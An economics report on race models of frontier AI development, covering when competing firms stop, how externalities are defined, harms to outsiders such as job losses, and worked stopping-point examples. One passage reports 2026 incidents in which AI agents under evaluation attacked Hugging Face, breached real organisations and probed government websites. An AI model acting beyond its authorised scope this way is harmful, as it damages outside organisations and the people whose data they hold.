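# Harms to outsiders in AI races: what profit-based models leave out and how that shifts the decision to stop

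## How a race model decides when a firm stops

In an AI race, developers of artificial intelligence each gain from being ahead of the others, so each has a reason to go faster or further than it otherwise would. The developers are mostly companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though some analyses treat states as developers too. Economists have written mathematical models of these races because the technology may be dangerous as well as profitable. For example, AI systems might escape human control or help someone build a deadly pathogen. The models have the fairly narrow purpose of predicting how far competing developers will push the technology before they stop.

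Most race models count only the developers' own profits. A race also affects customers, workers, the general public, people in other countries and people not yet born. In this report, an "outsider" is anyone the race affects who makes no choice in it, and a "participant" is a firm or state that does make choices. When a participant ignores its effect on others, economists call that effect an externality. This section describes how a firm in these models decides when to stop, before outsiders' losses and gains are included.

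### The parts of the model

A race model is a game in the economist's sense, defined by its players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of choices. An early and influential example is the 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, several firms each pick a level of safety between 0 and 1. Cutting safety improves a firm's chance of winning the race but makes disaster more likely if it does win, and a disaster leaves every firm with a payoff of 0. Because each firm chooses only once, the model is useful for studying how much safety firms give up, but it doesn't include a point at which a firm assesses the danger and decides to stop.

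For that, time has to enter. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, supply a model with very few moving parts:

- There are two firms, and each advances its technology at a fixed speed until it stops.
- The only choice is when to stop, and stopping is final. A firm that has stopped goes on selling what it has already built.
- Each firm earns a flow profit, meaning profit per unit of time, which rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.
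- While either firm is still developing, a disaster may strike that sends both firms' profits to zero for good.

The model assumes that stopping is final, which is a strong assumption. Fudenberg and Koh defend it in their August 2026 revision by arguing that a firm that abandons development would have to rebuild teams and infrastructure, which may cost enough to rule out a return for a long time. In a companion paper, they let firms pause and resume.

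Economists predict how a game will be played by looking for an equilibrium, a set of plans, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own plan. An equilibrium can be bad for every player. Two firms might both carry on even though each would prefer that both stop, because neither wants to stop alone.

### Profit over time, and the chance of losing it

A firm deciding whether to stop has to compare profits at different dates, some of which may never arrive. Two adjustments handle this.

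Discounting at a rate r makes one unit of profit that arrives s years from now worth e^(−rs) units today. A steady flow of profit of π per year, lasting forever, is then worth π/r today. At a discount rate of 0.1, a permanent flow of 1 per year is worth 10.

The hazard rate, usually written λ, is the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it hasn't struck yet. It differs from the probability of disaster over a whole period because the hazard applies only until disaster strikes. For example, a constant hazard of 0.5 per year gives a chance of disaster within one year of 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls the area under the hazard curve cumulative risk. The probability of survival is e raised to minus that area. A constant hazard of 0.05 per year over ten years therefore gives a cumulative risk of 0.5 and a survival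 probability of about 61%.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on the capability frontier, which is the capability level of the most advanced developer, so a laggard adds no danger by catching up. A leading firm can't guarantee an end to the danger by stopping, because a rival may overtake it and set a new frontier.

The modeller also assumes the hazard, and estimates of it differ widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three laboratories, uses a baseline of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It also reports results for 25%, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Lowering the assumption from 75% to 25% shrinks the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and coordination from 69 percentage points to 21. Race models are more useful for studying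 how a decision depends on the danger than for estimating the danger itself.

### Does the danger end when development ends?

A race model must also assume whether the danger is a transition risk, which arises only while capability is advancing, or a state risk, which persists as long as a capability exists. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book. Asteroid strikes are an example of a state risk, because the risk accumulates the longer one waits, and the creation of the first superintelligent AI is an example of a transition risk.

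*Racing to Ruin* models transition risk, which comes from developing the technology rather than using it. The risk disappears once all firms have stopped. One way to picture this is that disaster happens at some unknown capability level, which each advance might cross. A firm that stops before crossing it is safe, because every level it has reached has proved harmless.

In other models, the danger can continue after firms stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model the progress of safety research and institutions as a safety threshold that rises at a constant speed. The hazard depends on how far the capability frontier is ahead of this threshold, so if firms pause while above it, the danger continues until safety catches up. In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to the growing literature in which standing still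 is perfectly safe. If a given level of technology carries any permanent hazard, staying at that level forever makes catastrophe certain eventually, so long-term survival depends on reaching a safer state later. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, further development can lower risk, both by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making society rich enough to pay for more safety.

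This is a serious objection to transition-risk models as a full account of AI. A dangerous system is still dangerous after its developer stops training the next one. But transition risk is the natural place to start, because the case for stopping is strongest under it and the resulting rule is very simple.

### The stopping rule for one firm

Here, a single firm faces either no rival or one whose capability stays fixed. The firm's capability rises by one unit per unit of time, so t measures both its development time and its capability. Its current flow profit is π, and further development raises that profit at the proportional rate g.

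If the firm stops now, it keeps earning π forever with no risk. That is worth π/r.

Suppose it develops for a short extra time Δ instead, and then stops. Three things happen.

1. It earns πΔ during the extra time.
2. Disaster strikes with probability λΔ, and the firm gets nothing afterwards.
3. If disaster doesn't strike, flow profit is higher by the proportion gΔ from then on. That improved stream is worth (1 + gΔ)π/r, but it starts Δ later, which costs a fraction rΔ of its value.

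The value of the plan is therefore

πΔ + (1 − λΔ)(1 − rΔ)(1 + gΔ)π/r.

Multiplying out, and ignoring terms in Δ² because Δ is tiny, leaves

π/r + πΔ + (g − λ − r)Δπ/r.

The part that contains the discount rate, −rΔπ/r, is just −πΔ, and it cancels the profit earned along the way. What remains is

(π/r) × (1 + (g − λ)Δ).

This exceeds π/r exactly when g is greater than λ. So the firm continues while the proportional growth of its profit exceeds the hazard rate, and stops once it no longer does. Fudenberg and Koh derive the same condition for general profit functions.

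Under this rule, neither a firm's size nor its patience affects when it stops. A larger firm has more to gain from another step and more to lose, in the same proportion. A more patient firm cares more about the profits a disaster would destroy, but it also cares more about the higher profits another step would bring, and the two effects cancel.

Looking only one small step ahead works because Fudenberg and Koh assume what they call single-crossing, meaning that as the firm advances, the hazard overtakes profit growth once and stays above it. If the hazard peaked and then fell, a firm might do better to continue past the peak, and the rule would miss that. The model also leaves out the direct cost of development. Adding one would make the firm stop sooner, since the gain from each step would have to cover that cost as well as the risk.

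### A worked example

Let flow profit be e^(0.5t) and the hazard rate 0.05e^(0.4t). Profit then always grows at the proportional rate 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.05, a tenth of that, and climbs. The firm stops where they meet:

0.05e^(0.4t) = 0.5, so e^(0.4t) = 10, so t = ln(10)/0.4 ≈ 5.76.

This is the single-firm version of an example in *Racing to Ruin*. The numbers are illustrative, and a unit of t need not be a year.

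| Capability level t | Flow profit | Hazard rate | Chance of getting this far | Chance × flow profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.11 | 86% | 2.33 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 0.25 | 61% | 4.51 |
| 5.76 | 17.8 | 0.50 | 32% | 5.77 |
| 7 | 33.1 | 0.82 | 15% | 4.80 |

The last column also shows why the firm's patience doesn't affect when it stops. It lists the firm's expected profit per unit of time, allowing for the chance that disaster has wiped it out, and it peaks at the stopping point, 5.76. Stopping there gives the firm the highest expected profit it could have at every date, so it doesn't matter how the firm weighs near dates against distant ones.

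The fourth column is more alarming because this firm has accepted a 68% chance of disaster by the time it stops. Its choice still makes sense by its own valuation. With a discount rate of 0.1, stopping at the start would be worth 10, while planning to go on to 5.76 is worth about 46, even with that risk.

The stopping point is also not very sensitive to how dangerous the technology is. Doubling the hazard at every level only lowers the stopping point from 5.76 to ln(5)/0.4, or about 4.02. The hazard would have to be ten times higher at every level for the firm not to start at all.

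All of this assumes that the danger ends when the firm stops. If the hazard the firm has reached instead stays with it forever, it works like extra discounting, and a firm that stops has a profit stream worth π/(r + λ). By the same one-step argument, the firm continues as long as that value is rising. Profit grows at 0.5, while the hazard grows at 0.4 and r + λ grows more slowly still, so the value always rises and the firm never stops. Stopping would only keep the hazard from growing further, and for this firm that isn't worth the lost profit. A pause does help in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, but only because safety keeps improving in the meantime.

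### Whose losses the rule counts

The stopping rule accounts for a disaster only by setting the firm's payoff to zero afterward. Suppose one disaster would bankrupt the AI industry and leave everyone else more or less as they were, and another would kill a tenth of the world's population. If the two are equally likely at each capability level, the firm in the example stops at 5.76 in both cases. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh explicitly assume that disaster affects firms only through lost profit. They add that firms would find it easier to hold back if they bore any of society's losses.

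The rule also leaves out outsiders' gains. If better AI leads to a cure for a disease, the firm counts only what it can charge for its part in the cure, not what patients gain beyond that. So the rule alone doesn't make it obvious that a profit-seeking firm goes too far. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers when society as a whole should stop, weighing faster economic growth against the risk of human extinction. Someone deciding for society has different gains and losses at every step than a firm does. The remaining question is whether someone who also counted outsiders would stop above or below 5.76, and by how much.

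In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon said they supported this. If developers will have a large say in when to slow down or stop, it matters whether they weigh only their own losses.

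## What counts as a harm to someone outside the race

To work out when stopping an AI race would be best for everybody, we have to decide which effects on outsiders to count. This is hard because a race affects nearly everyone in some way. One new AI model can take a competitor's customers, raise electricity bills near a data centre, put translators out of work and slightly increase the chance of a catastrophe. Economists wouldn't treat all four effects alike, and they might not count some of them at all.

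### From Pigou's gap to an exact definition

Marciano (2010), in *Why markets do not fail*, credits the British economist Arthur Pigou with the most influential early analysis of externalities, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou compared an activity's marginal private product with its marginal social product. The first is what one more unit of the activity is worth, after costs, to whoever carries it out. The second is what that unit is worth to everyone together.

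The economics blog Knowledge Problem illustrates the gap between private and social product with a paper mill whose waste raises the costs of a water treatment plant on the same river. Suppose that one more tonne of paper earns the mill 10 and costs the plant 15. The private product is 10, so the mill makes the tonne, even though the social product is −5 and the two businesses together would be better off without it. When the effect on others is a benefit, the social product is larger than the private product, and the activity stops too soon.

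Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962) complained in *Externality* that the literature still had no rigorous definition of an externality, four decades after Pigou. They say an externality exists when one person's welfare depends on an activity that someone else controls. If A's welfare is u(x, y), where A chooses x and B chooses y, there is an externality at the margin whenever a small change in y would change u.

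That definition covers very many effects, so Buchanan and Stubblebine added a test. They call an externality Pareto-relevant if some change in the activity could make the affected party better off without making the acting party worse off. (A situation is Pareto-efficient if no such change is possible for anyone.) Let b be the money value of the last unit to the acting party, and d the money value of the damage it does to the other. If d is greater than b, the victim could pay the acting party an amount between b and d to give up that unit, and both would gain. For the tonne of paper, any payment between 10 and 15 would do. If d is smaller than b, the victim wouldn't be willing to pay enough. The harm is still real, but preventing it would cost more than it saves.

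The same goes for benefits. In an example from Knowledge Problem, a neighbour who loves someone's front garden offers the gardener $20. The externality was Pareto-relevant if the gardener then plants more flowers, but not if the gardener keeps the money and plants nothing, in which case the payment only transfers $20.

The single firm in the earlier example stops at a capability level of 5.76, where profit growth exactly matches the hazard rate. The last small step of development is therefore worth nothing to the firm, so any net harm that step does to outsiders, however small, is Pareto-relevant. If the firm had planned to stop at level 4, a little more development at that point would be worth about 18.6 per unit of capability to it. Outsiders who stood to lose 10 per unit there would suffer an externality, but they couldn't pay the firm enough to make stopping worthwhile.

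When a harm is Pareto-relevant, a mutually beneficial change exists, but people won't necessarily arrange it. Millions of outsiders can't easily pool their money to pay a developer. Solving that problem is a matter of designing taxes and bargaining.

Arrow (1970) argues in *Political and Economic Evaluation of Social Effects and Externalities* that externalities depend on how an economy is organised. If a court made the mill pay the plant 15 for every tonne, the same waste would enter the river, but the mill would now count the damage. A change in the law can therefore change which harms an AI developer ignores and which it takes into account.

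*On the definition of externality as a missing market* (Berta, 2017) describes a dispute over whether "externality" should cover only accidental side effects, as Ezra Mishan, William Baumol and Wallace Oates wanted, or any effect on another person that has no price. The wider definition suits AI races better. If a state developed AI to coerce its neighbours, it would make little sense to leave their loss out of the social calculation because it was deliberate.

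### Rivals, disasters and everyday harm

Writing on AI races often uses "externality" for several different losses. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who usually defends free markets, for example, compares an AI catastrophe to global pollution, a cost that companies impose on everyone. It then describes a market failure in which all the participants see the danger and would accept less wealth for less risk, but competition keeps them going. This second failure is a loss the participants cause one another, and it could exist even if nobody lived outside the industry.

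The difference matters for the essay's tentative proposal to let AI companies collude to slow down. A cartel could deal with the losses its members cause one another, but if it cared only about profit, it would still ignore most of the harm a catastrophe would do to the public.

| Effect | Example | Who loses | Would the firms count it if they acted as one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival harm | A new model takes a competitor's customers | The competing firm | Yes |
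| Outsider harm through a shared disaster | Someone uses AI to start a pandemic | The public, and the firms too | Only the firms' own lost profits |
| Outsider harm without a disaster | An AI system damages a hospital's computers | The hospital and its patients | No, unless the firms lose sales or pay damages |

Fudenberg and Koh's model includes the harms in the first two rows only through their effect on the firms' profits, and it leaves out the last row entirely. In the model, a harm that doesn't affect the firms' profits doesn't change when they stop.

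### Harm before anything is on sale

AI systems that were still being tested have already caused harm of this kind. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the same month that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

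Anadolu Agency reported another case in July 2026, in which three Anthropic models had, by the company's account, breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

None of the affected organisations had any say in how the developers trained or tested their models. Hugging Face works in the AI industry, but it counts as an outsider here because it wasn't racing to build the most capable system. A break-in first harms the organisation that has to find it, repair its systems and check what happened to its data. It can also harm the people whose data the organisation holds.

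The developers lost time as well. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Such a delay gives a company a reason to prevent further incidents, but it doesn't compensate the victim.

These cases don't fit neatly into a model where development is dangerous only because it might end in disaster. The harm was much smaller than a disaster, and the developers stayed in business. It also didn't depend on selling anything, so it could occur without any customer benefiting from a finished product. A fuller model would include ongoing harm to outsiders for as long as development continues, whether or not a disaster occurs.

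### Losses that pass through prices

Some harms from AI, such as a break-in, affect the victim directly, but many other effects reach people through prices, and economists usually treat those differently. *The Problem of Externalities*, a chapter of a public finance textbook, warns that defining externalities as "third-party effects" is too loose for policy because almost any important economic activity affects third parties.

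The standard way to narrow down which effects count is Jacob Viner's 1931 distinction between technological and pecuniary externalities. A technological externality directly affects someone's welfare or production without going through the price system, like waste in a river. It needn't involve technology in the everyday sense. A pecuniary externality works through a price. As Berta explains, Tibor Scitovsky restated the distinction in 1954 and applied it to direct effects between consumers as well as producers.

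Suppose a new data centre raises the local price of electricity by one cent per unit, and a nearby town still buys a million units a month. The town then pays electricity sellers $10,000 more each month. The townspeople are worse off, but the sellers gain the same amount, so the price rise is a pecuniary externality. Smoke from the power station would be a technological externality, because nobody gains what the townspeople lose by breathing it.

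Much of the harm to rivals is also pecuniary. When a better AI model takes a competitor's customers, gains to the customers and the new supplier offset much of the competitor's loss. Counting only that loss would make almost any improvement look harmful.

In the 1950s this distinction seemed to leave few externalities to worry about. Marciano reports that Scitovsky thought real examples of technological externalities were "few and exceptional", and that Francis Bator could find only one in the literature, a beekeeper whose bees feed on a neighbour's apple blossom. Medema (2020) attributes this to what economists were studying at the time. They wanted to know which conditions a competitive economy must meet to be efficient, whereas Pigou had studied pollution. Economists returned to externalities as practical problems only when they took up environmental and urban questions.

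One of those conditions, which Arrow calls the universality of markets, explains why price effects normally cancel out and when they don't. Roughly, it requires that everything affecting a person's welfare be something that person can buy or sell at a known price. If that holds, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto-efficient. In reality it doesn't, because people can't buy insurance against every misfortune or borrow freely against future earnings.

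In 1986 Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that pecuniary externalities can reduce total welfare when markets are incomplete or information is imperfect. For example, suppose a worker who has just lost her job would give up $1.50 next year to have $1 today, and an investor would give up $1 today for $1.10 next year. Both would gain from a trade, but no one will lend to her against wages from a job she hasn't found. If a price change takes $1 from her today and gives it to the investor, her loss equals his gain in dollars, but the money has moved away from the person who needs it sooner. A policy that moved $1 from the investor to her today and $1.30 back next year would make both of them better off. With complete markets, they would already have made that trade, so a policy could not improve on it.

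### Job losses as a test of the distinction

In AI, this distinction matters most for job losses. On the simple view, a layoff is pecuniary because it works through the labour market. The worker loses a wage, the employer saves it, and if AI does the job more cheaply, there is a net gain.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competition can turn layoffs into a loss for everyone. In their model, competing employers each choose what share of their workers' tasks to give to AI. Laid-off workers have less to spend, so demand for the industry's goods falls. Each employer keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but bears only a fraction of the lost demand, and its rivals bear the rest.

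In the paper's illustrative example, a task costs 100 in wages and 30 with AI, so automating it saves 70. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost pay, and workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, so each automated task removes 35 of spending. With seven employers, the one that automates loses 5 of that spending and the other six lose a total of 30.

Fitting AI into the business also gets harder as automation spreads, so the cost of automating the next task rises steadily from 0 to 100. An employer acting alone automates tasks until that cost reaches 65, which is the saving of 70 minus its own 5 of lost demand, and so automates 65% of them. If all seven employers chose together, they would subtract the full 35 of lost demand from the saving and stop at 35%.

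| Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per original job | Workers' income per original job |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 35% (best for the employers together) | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| 65% (what competing employers choose) | +1.6 | 54.5 |

Moving from 35% to 65% costs workers 21 per original job and owners 4.5. This is why Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the loss isn't a mere transfer. If everything the workers lost had gone to the owners, profits would have risen.

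In the model, the amount of automation a planner would allow also depends heavily on whose losses count. Cutting automation from 65% to 35% corrects only the harm that employers do to one another, with no weight on workers. With these numbers, a planner who gave workers' income half as much weight as profits would allow no automation.

There are good reasons to doubt that result, because the basic model measures welfare in money and holds the industry's output fixed, so weaker demand only lowers prices. The industry still makes and sells the same goods, and anyone whose income hasn't fallen can buy more of them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge, when they discuss more productive AI, that their measure understates what people gain from lower prices. The same objection applies to the basic model.

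Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also concede that in an economy without frictions the loss would be pecuniary. Owners save more of their income than workers do, so interest rates would fall until other people's borrowing and investment replaced the missing demand. The loss becomes real if rates are already near zero and can't fall far enough, or if displaced workers can't borrow, which is Greenwald and Stiglitz's case. They offer this as an argument about robustness because their one-period model has no interest rate.

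The effect would reverse if laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs. Each employer's automation would then raise demand for its rivals, and competing employers would automate too little. The authors think this unlikely, because past studies found that displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. But they also say displacement so far hasn't reached the scale their mechanism needs. US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI in about 55,000 of them.

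The competitors in this model are companies that use AI, whereas an AI race is between the companies that build it. Both the employers in the model and their workers are therefore outsiders to a developer deciding when to stop. When a worker loses wages, the employer's saving has to be counted too, so not every lost wage is a net loss to society. The losses with no matching gain are months of unwanted unemployment, skills that lose their use, hardship that a loan could have prevented, and goods that nobody makes because demand has collapsed.

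### Who is outside the race?

Whether someone counts as an outsider depends on choice, and many people have a little of it. Suppose a customer chooses to pay $20 a month for an AI service and would have paid up to $50. The developer counts her $20 but not the extra $30 of benefit, so that $30 belongs among outsiders' gains from development. Berta suggests calling someone who can't control an effect an "externality taker", by analogy with a buyer who has to take the market price as given. This customer controls whether she receives the $30 benefit, since she can choose not to subscribe, but she is an externality taker when it comes to disaster because cancelling would make no noticeable difference to the risk.

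An engineer at an AI lab is closer to the decision. Her salary may partly compensate her for the danger she thinks she is helping to create, and the value of any shares she owns depends on the firm's profits. But the salary covers at most her own risk, not her neighbours'. She also has little power to stop the race by quitting, since, as *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* points out, the effect depends only on how much better she is than her replacement. A reader of the essay objected that this excuse doesn't work for a chief executive, who controls where the company's resources go. It seems right to treat the executive as part of the participant and most employees as outsiders who also have a stake in its profits.

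A pension saver can be both an investor in an AI developer and an outsider to the race. If she has $200,000 saved and 1% of it is in the developer, the developer's concern for its own profits protects $2,000 of her money. It doesn't protect her life or the other $198,000, which a large enough disaster would also wipe out. An accurate calculation would count the $2,000 once, as part of the firm's profit, and everything else as an outsider's possible loss.

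Someone in a country with no advanced AI lab is more clearly an outsider. They may gain from AI products, but they can't vote in the countries whose governments could regulate the developers. In models where the participants are states, they differ from citizens of the competing states, whose own governments may at least partly represent their interests.

People not yet born can't buy, sell, vote or sue. Arrow notes that most meaningful future transactions can't take place on any existing market, and in transactions with future generations, one party doesn't exist yet. Buchanan and Stubblebine criticised Pigou for looking only at the party who acts, when a bargain over an externality needs two. A change in AI development might well do more good for people born in 2100 than harm to anyone alive now, but those future people can't offer to pay for it. Extinction is a harder problem because it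 would prevent future people from ever existing. Whether they would lose anything depends on how one values future lives, which the definition of an externality doesn't settle.

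## How far profit-seeking rivals push the frontier

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. Their model counts only the firms' own profits, so any harm in it falls on the rivals themselves.

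### Two firms and one hazard

This example has two identical firms, whereas the single firm in the earlier one had no moving rival. A firm at capability x earns flow profit π(x, y) when its rival is at capability y. Both firms advance at the same speed, so they stay level while both are developing.

Because the hazard depends only on the leader, a firm that stops alone loses ground without making anyone safer.

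Fudenberg and Koh start with conditions that favour cooperation. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational. Both also know exactly how dangerous every capability level is, which no real developer does.

One more assumption concerns the effect of a rival's progress on a firm's incentive to advance. The stopping rule compares the hazard with the proportional growth of profit, so the important thing is whether a rival's progress changes that proportion. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more capable rival never makes it smaller. (The technical name is log-supermodularity, and it means that the cross-derivative of log π(x, y) is never negative.)

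Suppose a firm earns 100 and a new model would add 10, a gain of 10%. If a rival's release first cuts the firm's profit to 50 and the new model would still add 10, the gain is 20%, so the firm has a stronger reason to advance. The assumption that the model would still add 10 would fail in a market where customers only want the best model, since a firm that has fallen behind might gain almost nothing from a modest improvement.

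### The ceiling

Suppose a firm is level with its rival at capability t and believes that the rival is about to stop for good. This belief makes continuing look as attractive as possible, because all the firm's further progress would become a lead. The firm continues if, with the rival fixed at t, its profit would grow at a proportional rate higher than the hazard rate. If the rival keeps up instead, the firm forms the same mistaken belief a moment later.

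The ceiling is the first capability level at which even this over-optimistic firm would stop. In symbols, it is the lowest t at which

∂ log π(x, y)/∂x ≤ λ(t), with x = y = t.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier does not pass this level in any equilibrium. They work backwards from what would happen if the firms reached it.

1. Suppose one firm has already stopped, at or below the ceiling. The other firm's rival really is frozen now. By log-supermodularity, having a rival further behind doesn't increase its proportional gain, so it stops at the ceiling if it hasn't stopped already.
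2. Suppose instead that both firms reach the ceiling. Either one can stop, knowing that the other will see this and, by step 1, stop immediately. The firm that stops first therefore keeps its current profit forever, with a level rival and no further risk.
3. Going on can't be worth more than that. The best a firm could hope for is that its rival stays put while it advances, and at the ceiling even that is worth less than stopping. If the rival advances too, the firm's profit is lower still.

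The same reasoning works for more than two firms, because each one that stops knows that the others will see it and follow.

### The floor

The floor is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. It is the lowest t at which the proportional growth of π(t, 0) from the firm's own progress is at most λ(t). Fudenberg and Koh call this the stopping point of a monopolist, although the rival may still be selling something.

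In every equilibrium, the firms push the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would. The last firm to stop has a rival that is at the starting point or further along. By log-supermodularity, its incentive to advance is therefore at least as strong as the monopolist's, so it goes at least as far. Stopping together before the monopolist's stopping point is not an equilibrium, because either firm could wait an instant, see the other stop, and continue alone to a point it prefers.

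Between these bounds, either both firms stop together at the ceiling, or they stop at different times and the leader stops short of it. In the August revision of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh add an exact condition for the firms always to stop together at the ceiling. A firm must earn more by stopping there with its rival than by stopping first at any earlier point. A heavy penalty for falling behind helps to meet this condition, so firms facing such a penalty tend to go all the way to the ceiling.

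### A contest for market share

One of the examples in the paper is a contest in which the firms divide a growing market. A firm's profit is

e^(βx) × e^(γx)/(e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

The first part is the size of the prize, which grows with the firm's own capability at rate β. The second is the firm's share, where γ measures how strongly customers respond to a lead. The hazard is λ₀e^(κt).

When the firms are level, each has half the market and a small step forward raises a firm's profit at the rate β + γ/2. When the rival is at the start, the rate is β + γ/(e^(γt) + 1), which is smaller because the leader already has most of the customers. So

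ceiling = (1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀),

and the floor is the t that solves β + γ/(e^(γt) + 1) = λ₀e^(κt).

With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the ceiling is ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.47, and the floor is about 1.91. The chance of disaster is 44% by the floor and 78% by the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh work out the equilibrium in which one particular firm is expected to stop first. With these numbers, both firms go to the ceiling. Once γ is above about 1.8, that firm stops early and accepts a smaller share. In return, it faces a lower chance of disaster, because a leader with a distant rival has less left to win and stops sooner.

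If both firms advance together, neither wins any share from the other, so each firm's profit grows only as fast as the prize, at 0.3. If they could agree on a common stopping point, the best one for both would be ln(1.5)/0.4, or about 1.01, which is below the floor and carries a 22% chance of disaster. Changing γ wouldn't move this point, but doubling γ to 2 would raise the ceiling to 4.68.

A bigger market doesn't always prolong a race, however. Fudenberg and Koh also consider two firms that choose how much to produce and use better technology to cut their costs. In this case, a larger market lowers both the ceiling and the floor, because firms in a large market already have wide profit margins and a further cost reduction adds proportionally less.

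### What the rivals cost each other

The running example needs only one change to include a rival. Let each firm's profit be

e^(0.5 × own capability − 0.25 × rival's capability),

with the same hazard as before, 0.05e^(0.4t). If the rival is at the start, this is the single firm's profit function. The rival's progress lowers a firm's profit but leaves its proportional gain from its own progress at 0.5, wherever the rival is. The ceiling and the floor therefore coincide at ln(10)/0.4, or about 5.76, and in every equilibrium both firms stop there.

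This is the same point where the single firm stopped, so competition hasn't moved the frontier in this example. It has made racing less profitable for each firm, though, because a firm loses much of what it gains from its own progress to its rival's progress.

Suppose the firms could commit to a common cap, so that both race to some level and then both stop. One more step together raises each firm's profit at a rate of 0.5 through its own progress and lowers it at a rate of 0.25 through its rival's. A higher cap is worth having only while the difference, 0.25, exceeds the hazard. The joint-profit stopping point is therefore where

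0.05e^(0.4t) = 0.25, so t = ln(5)/0.4 ≈ 4.02.

For any profit function, the firms together should stop when

∂ log π/∂x + ∂ log π/∂y ≤ λ(t), with x = y = t.

The second term, the rival harm, is negative, and each firm leaves it out when it decides for itself. The July version of the paper calls it the "rival externality". Fudenberg and Koh use it to measure how much the firms lose from delay, and they don't propose the common cap as a target.

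The table shows what each choice is worth to a firm at the start of the race, with a discount rate of 0.1.

| Outcome | Chance of disaster | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop at the start | 0% | 10.0 |
| Both stop at 4.02 | 39% | 15.6 |
| One stops at 4.02, the other at 5.76 | 68% | 8.9 for the first to stop, 18.5 for the other |
| Both stop at 5.76 | 68% | 13.9 |

Each firm would rather they both stopped at 4.02 than at 5.76. But each does better by going on, whether its rival stops at 4.02 (18.5 instead of 15.6) or goes on too (13.9 instead of 8.9). This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Stopping is final, so a firm can't deter its rival by threatening to restart.

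Above the ceiling, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does, so it needs only confidence that the other will. The firms can therefore agree without enforcement at 5.76, but not at 4.02.

A merger wouldn't have the same effect as a common cap. Someone who owned both firms would leave one at its starting level and develop only the other, to about 5.70. The combined profits would then be worth more than 46, compared with about 31 under the cap. The cap lowers the frontier because it stops either firm from pulling ahead, and a single owner would have no reason to prevent that.

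Rival harm alone accounts for the gap between 5.76 and 4.02. Even under a perfect agreement, the firms would accept a 39% chance of disaster, because they would count only their profits. Whether that risk is too high or too low for everyone else depends on the social stopping point, which also reflects effects on outsiders.

### When news of a stop arrives late

The ceiling holds because a firm that stops there can count on its rival to notice and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that news of the stop takes a random amount of time to reach the rival. Until it does, the rival keeps gaining on the firm that stopped, and the danger continues.

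To study this, they keep the profit function above but set the hazard at a constant 1. This is above 0.5 from the start, so both firms would stop immediately if each learned instantly when the other stopped. With a discount rate of 0.1, and measured per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm. Racing until disaster is worth 1/0.85, or about 1.18. Stopping without the rival ever finding out is worth 1/1.35, or about 0.74.

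Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and h the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the news arrives at a rate below

ra/(λ − a + h) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15.

At a hazard of 1, stopping is worthwhile unless the rival takes more than 15 units of time, on average, to notice the stop. A race at that hazard lasts only one unit on average before disaster, so with a 15-unit delay the rival has about a 6% chance of noticing in time. Even that small chance is enough, because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 7 units.

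When the delay is too long, racing forever is the worst equilibrium, but there are others in which both firms stop. When news arrives faster than the threshold, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example. They may still stop too late, because each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped, a situation economists call a war of attrition. In general, if news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. The proof assumes the hazard stays below a fixed limit, so it doesn't cover the running example, where the hazard rises without limit.

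### When a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop

A firm may also worry that its rival will keep going whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call this rival "crazy", although a sane company convinced the technology was safe would behave the same way. They call a firm's confidence that its rival is rational "trust" in the July version and "perceived rationality" in the August version.

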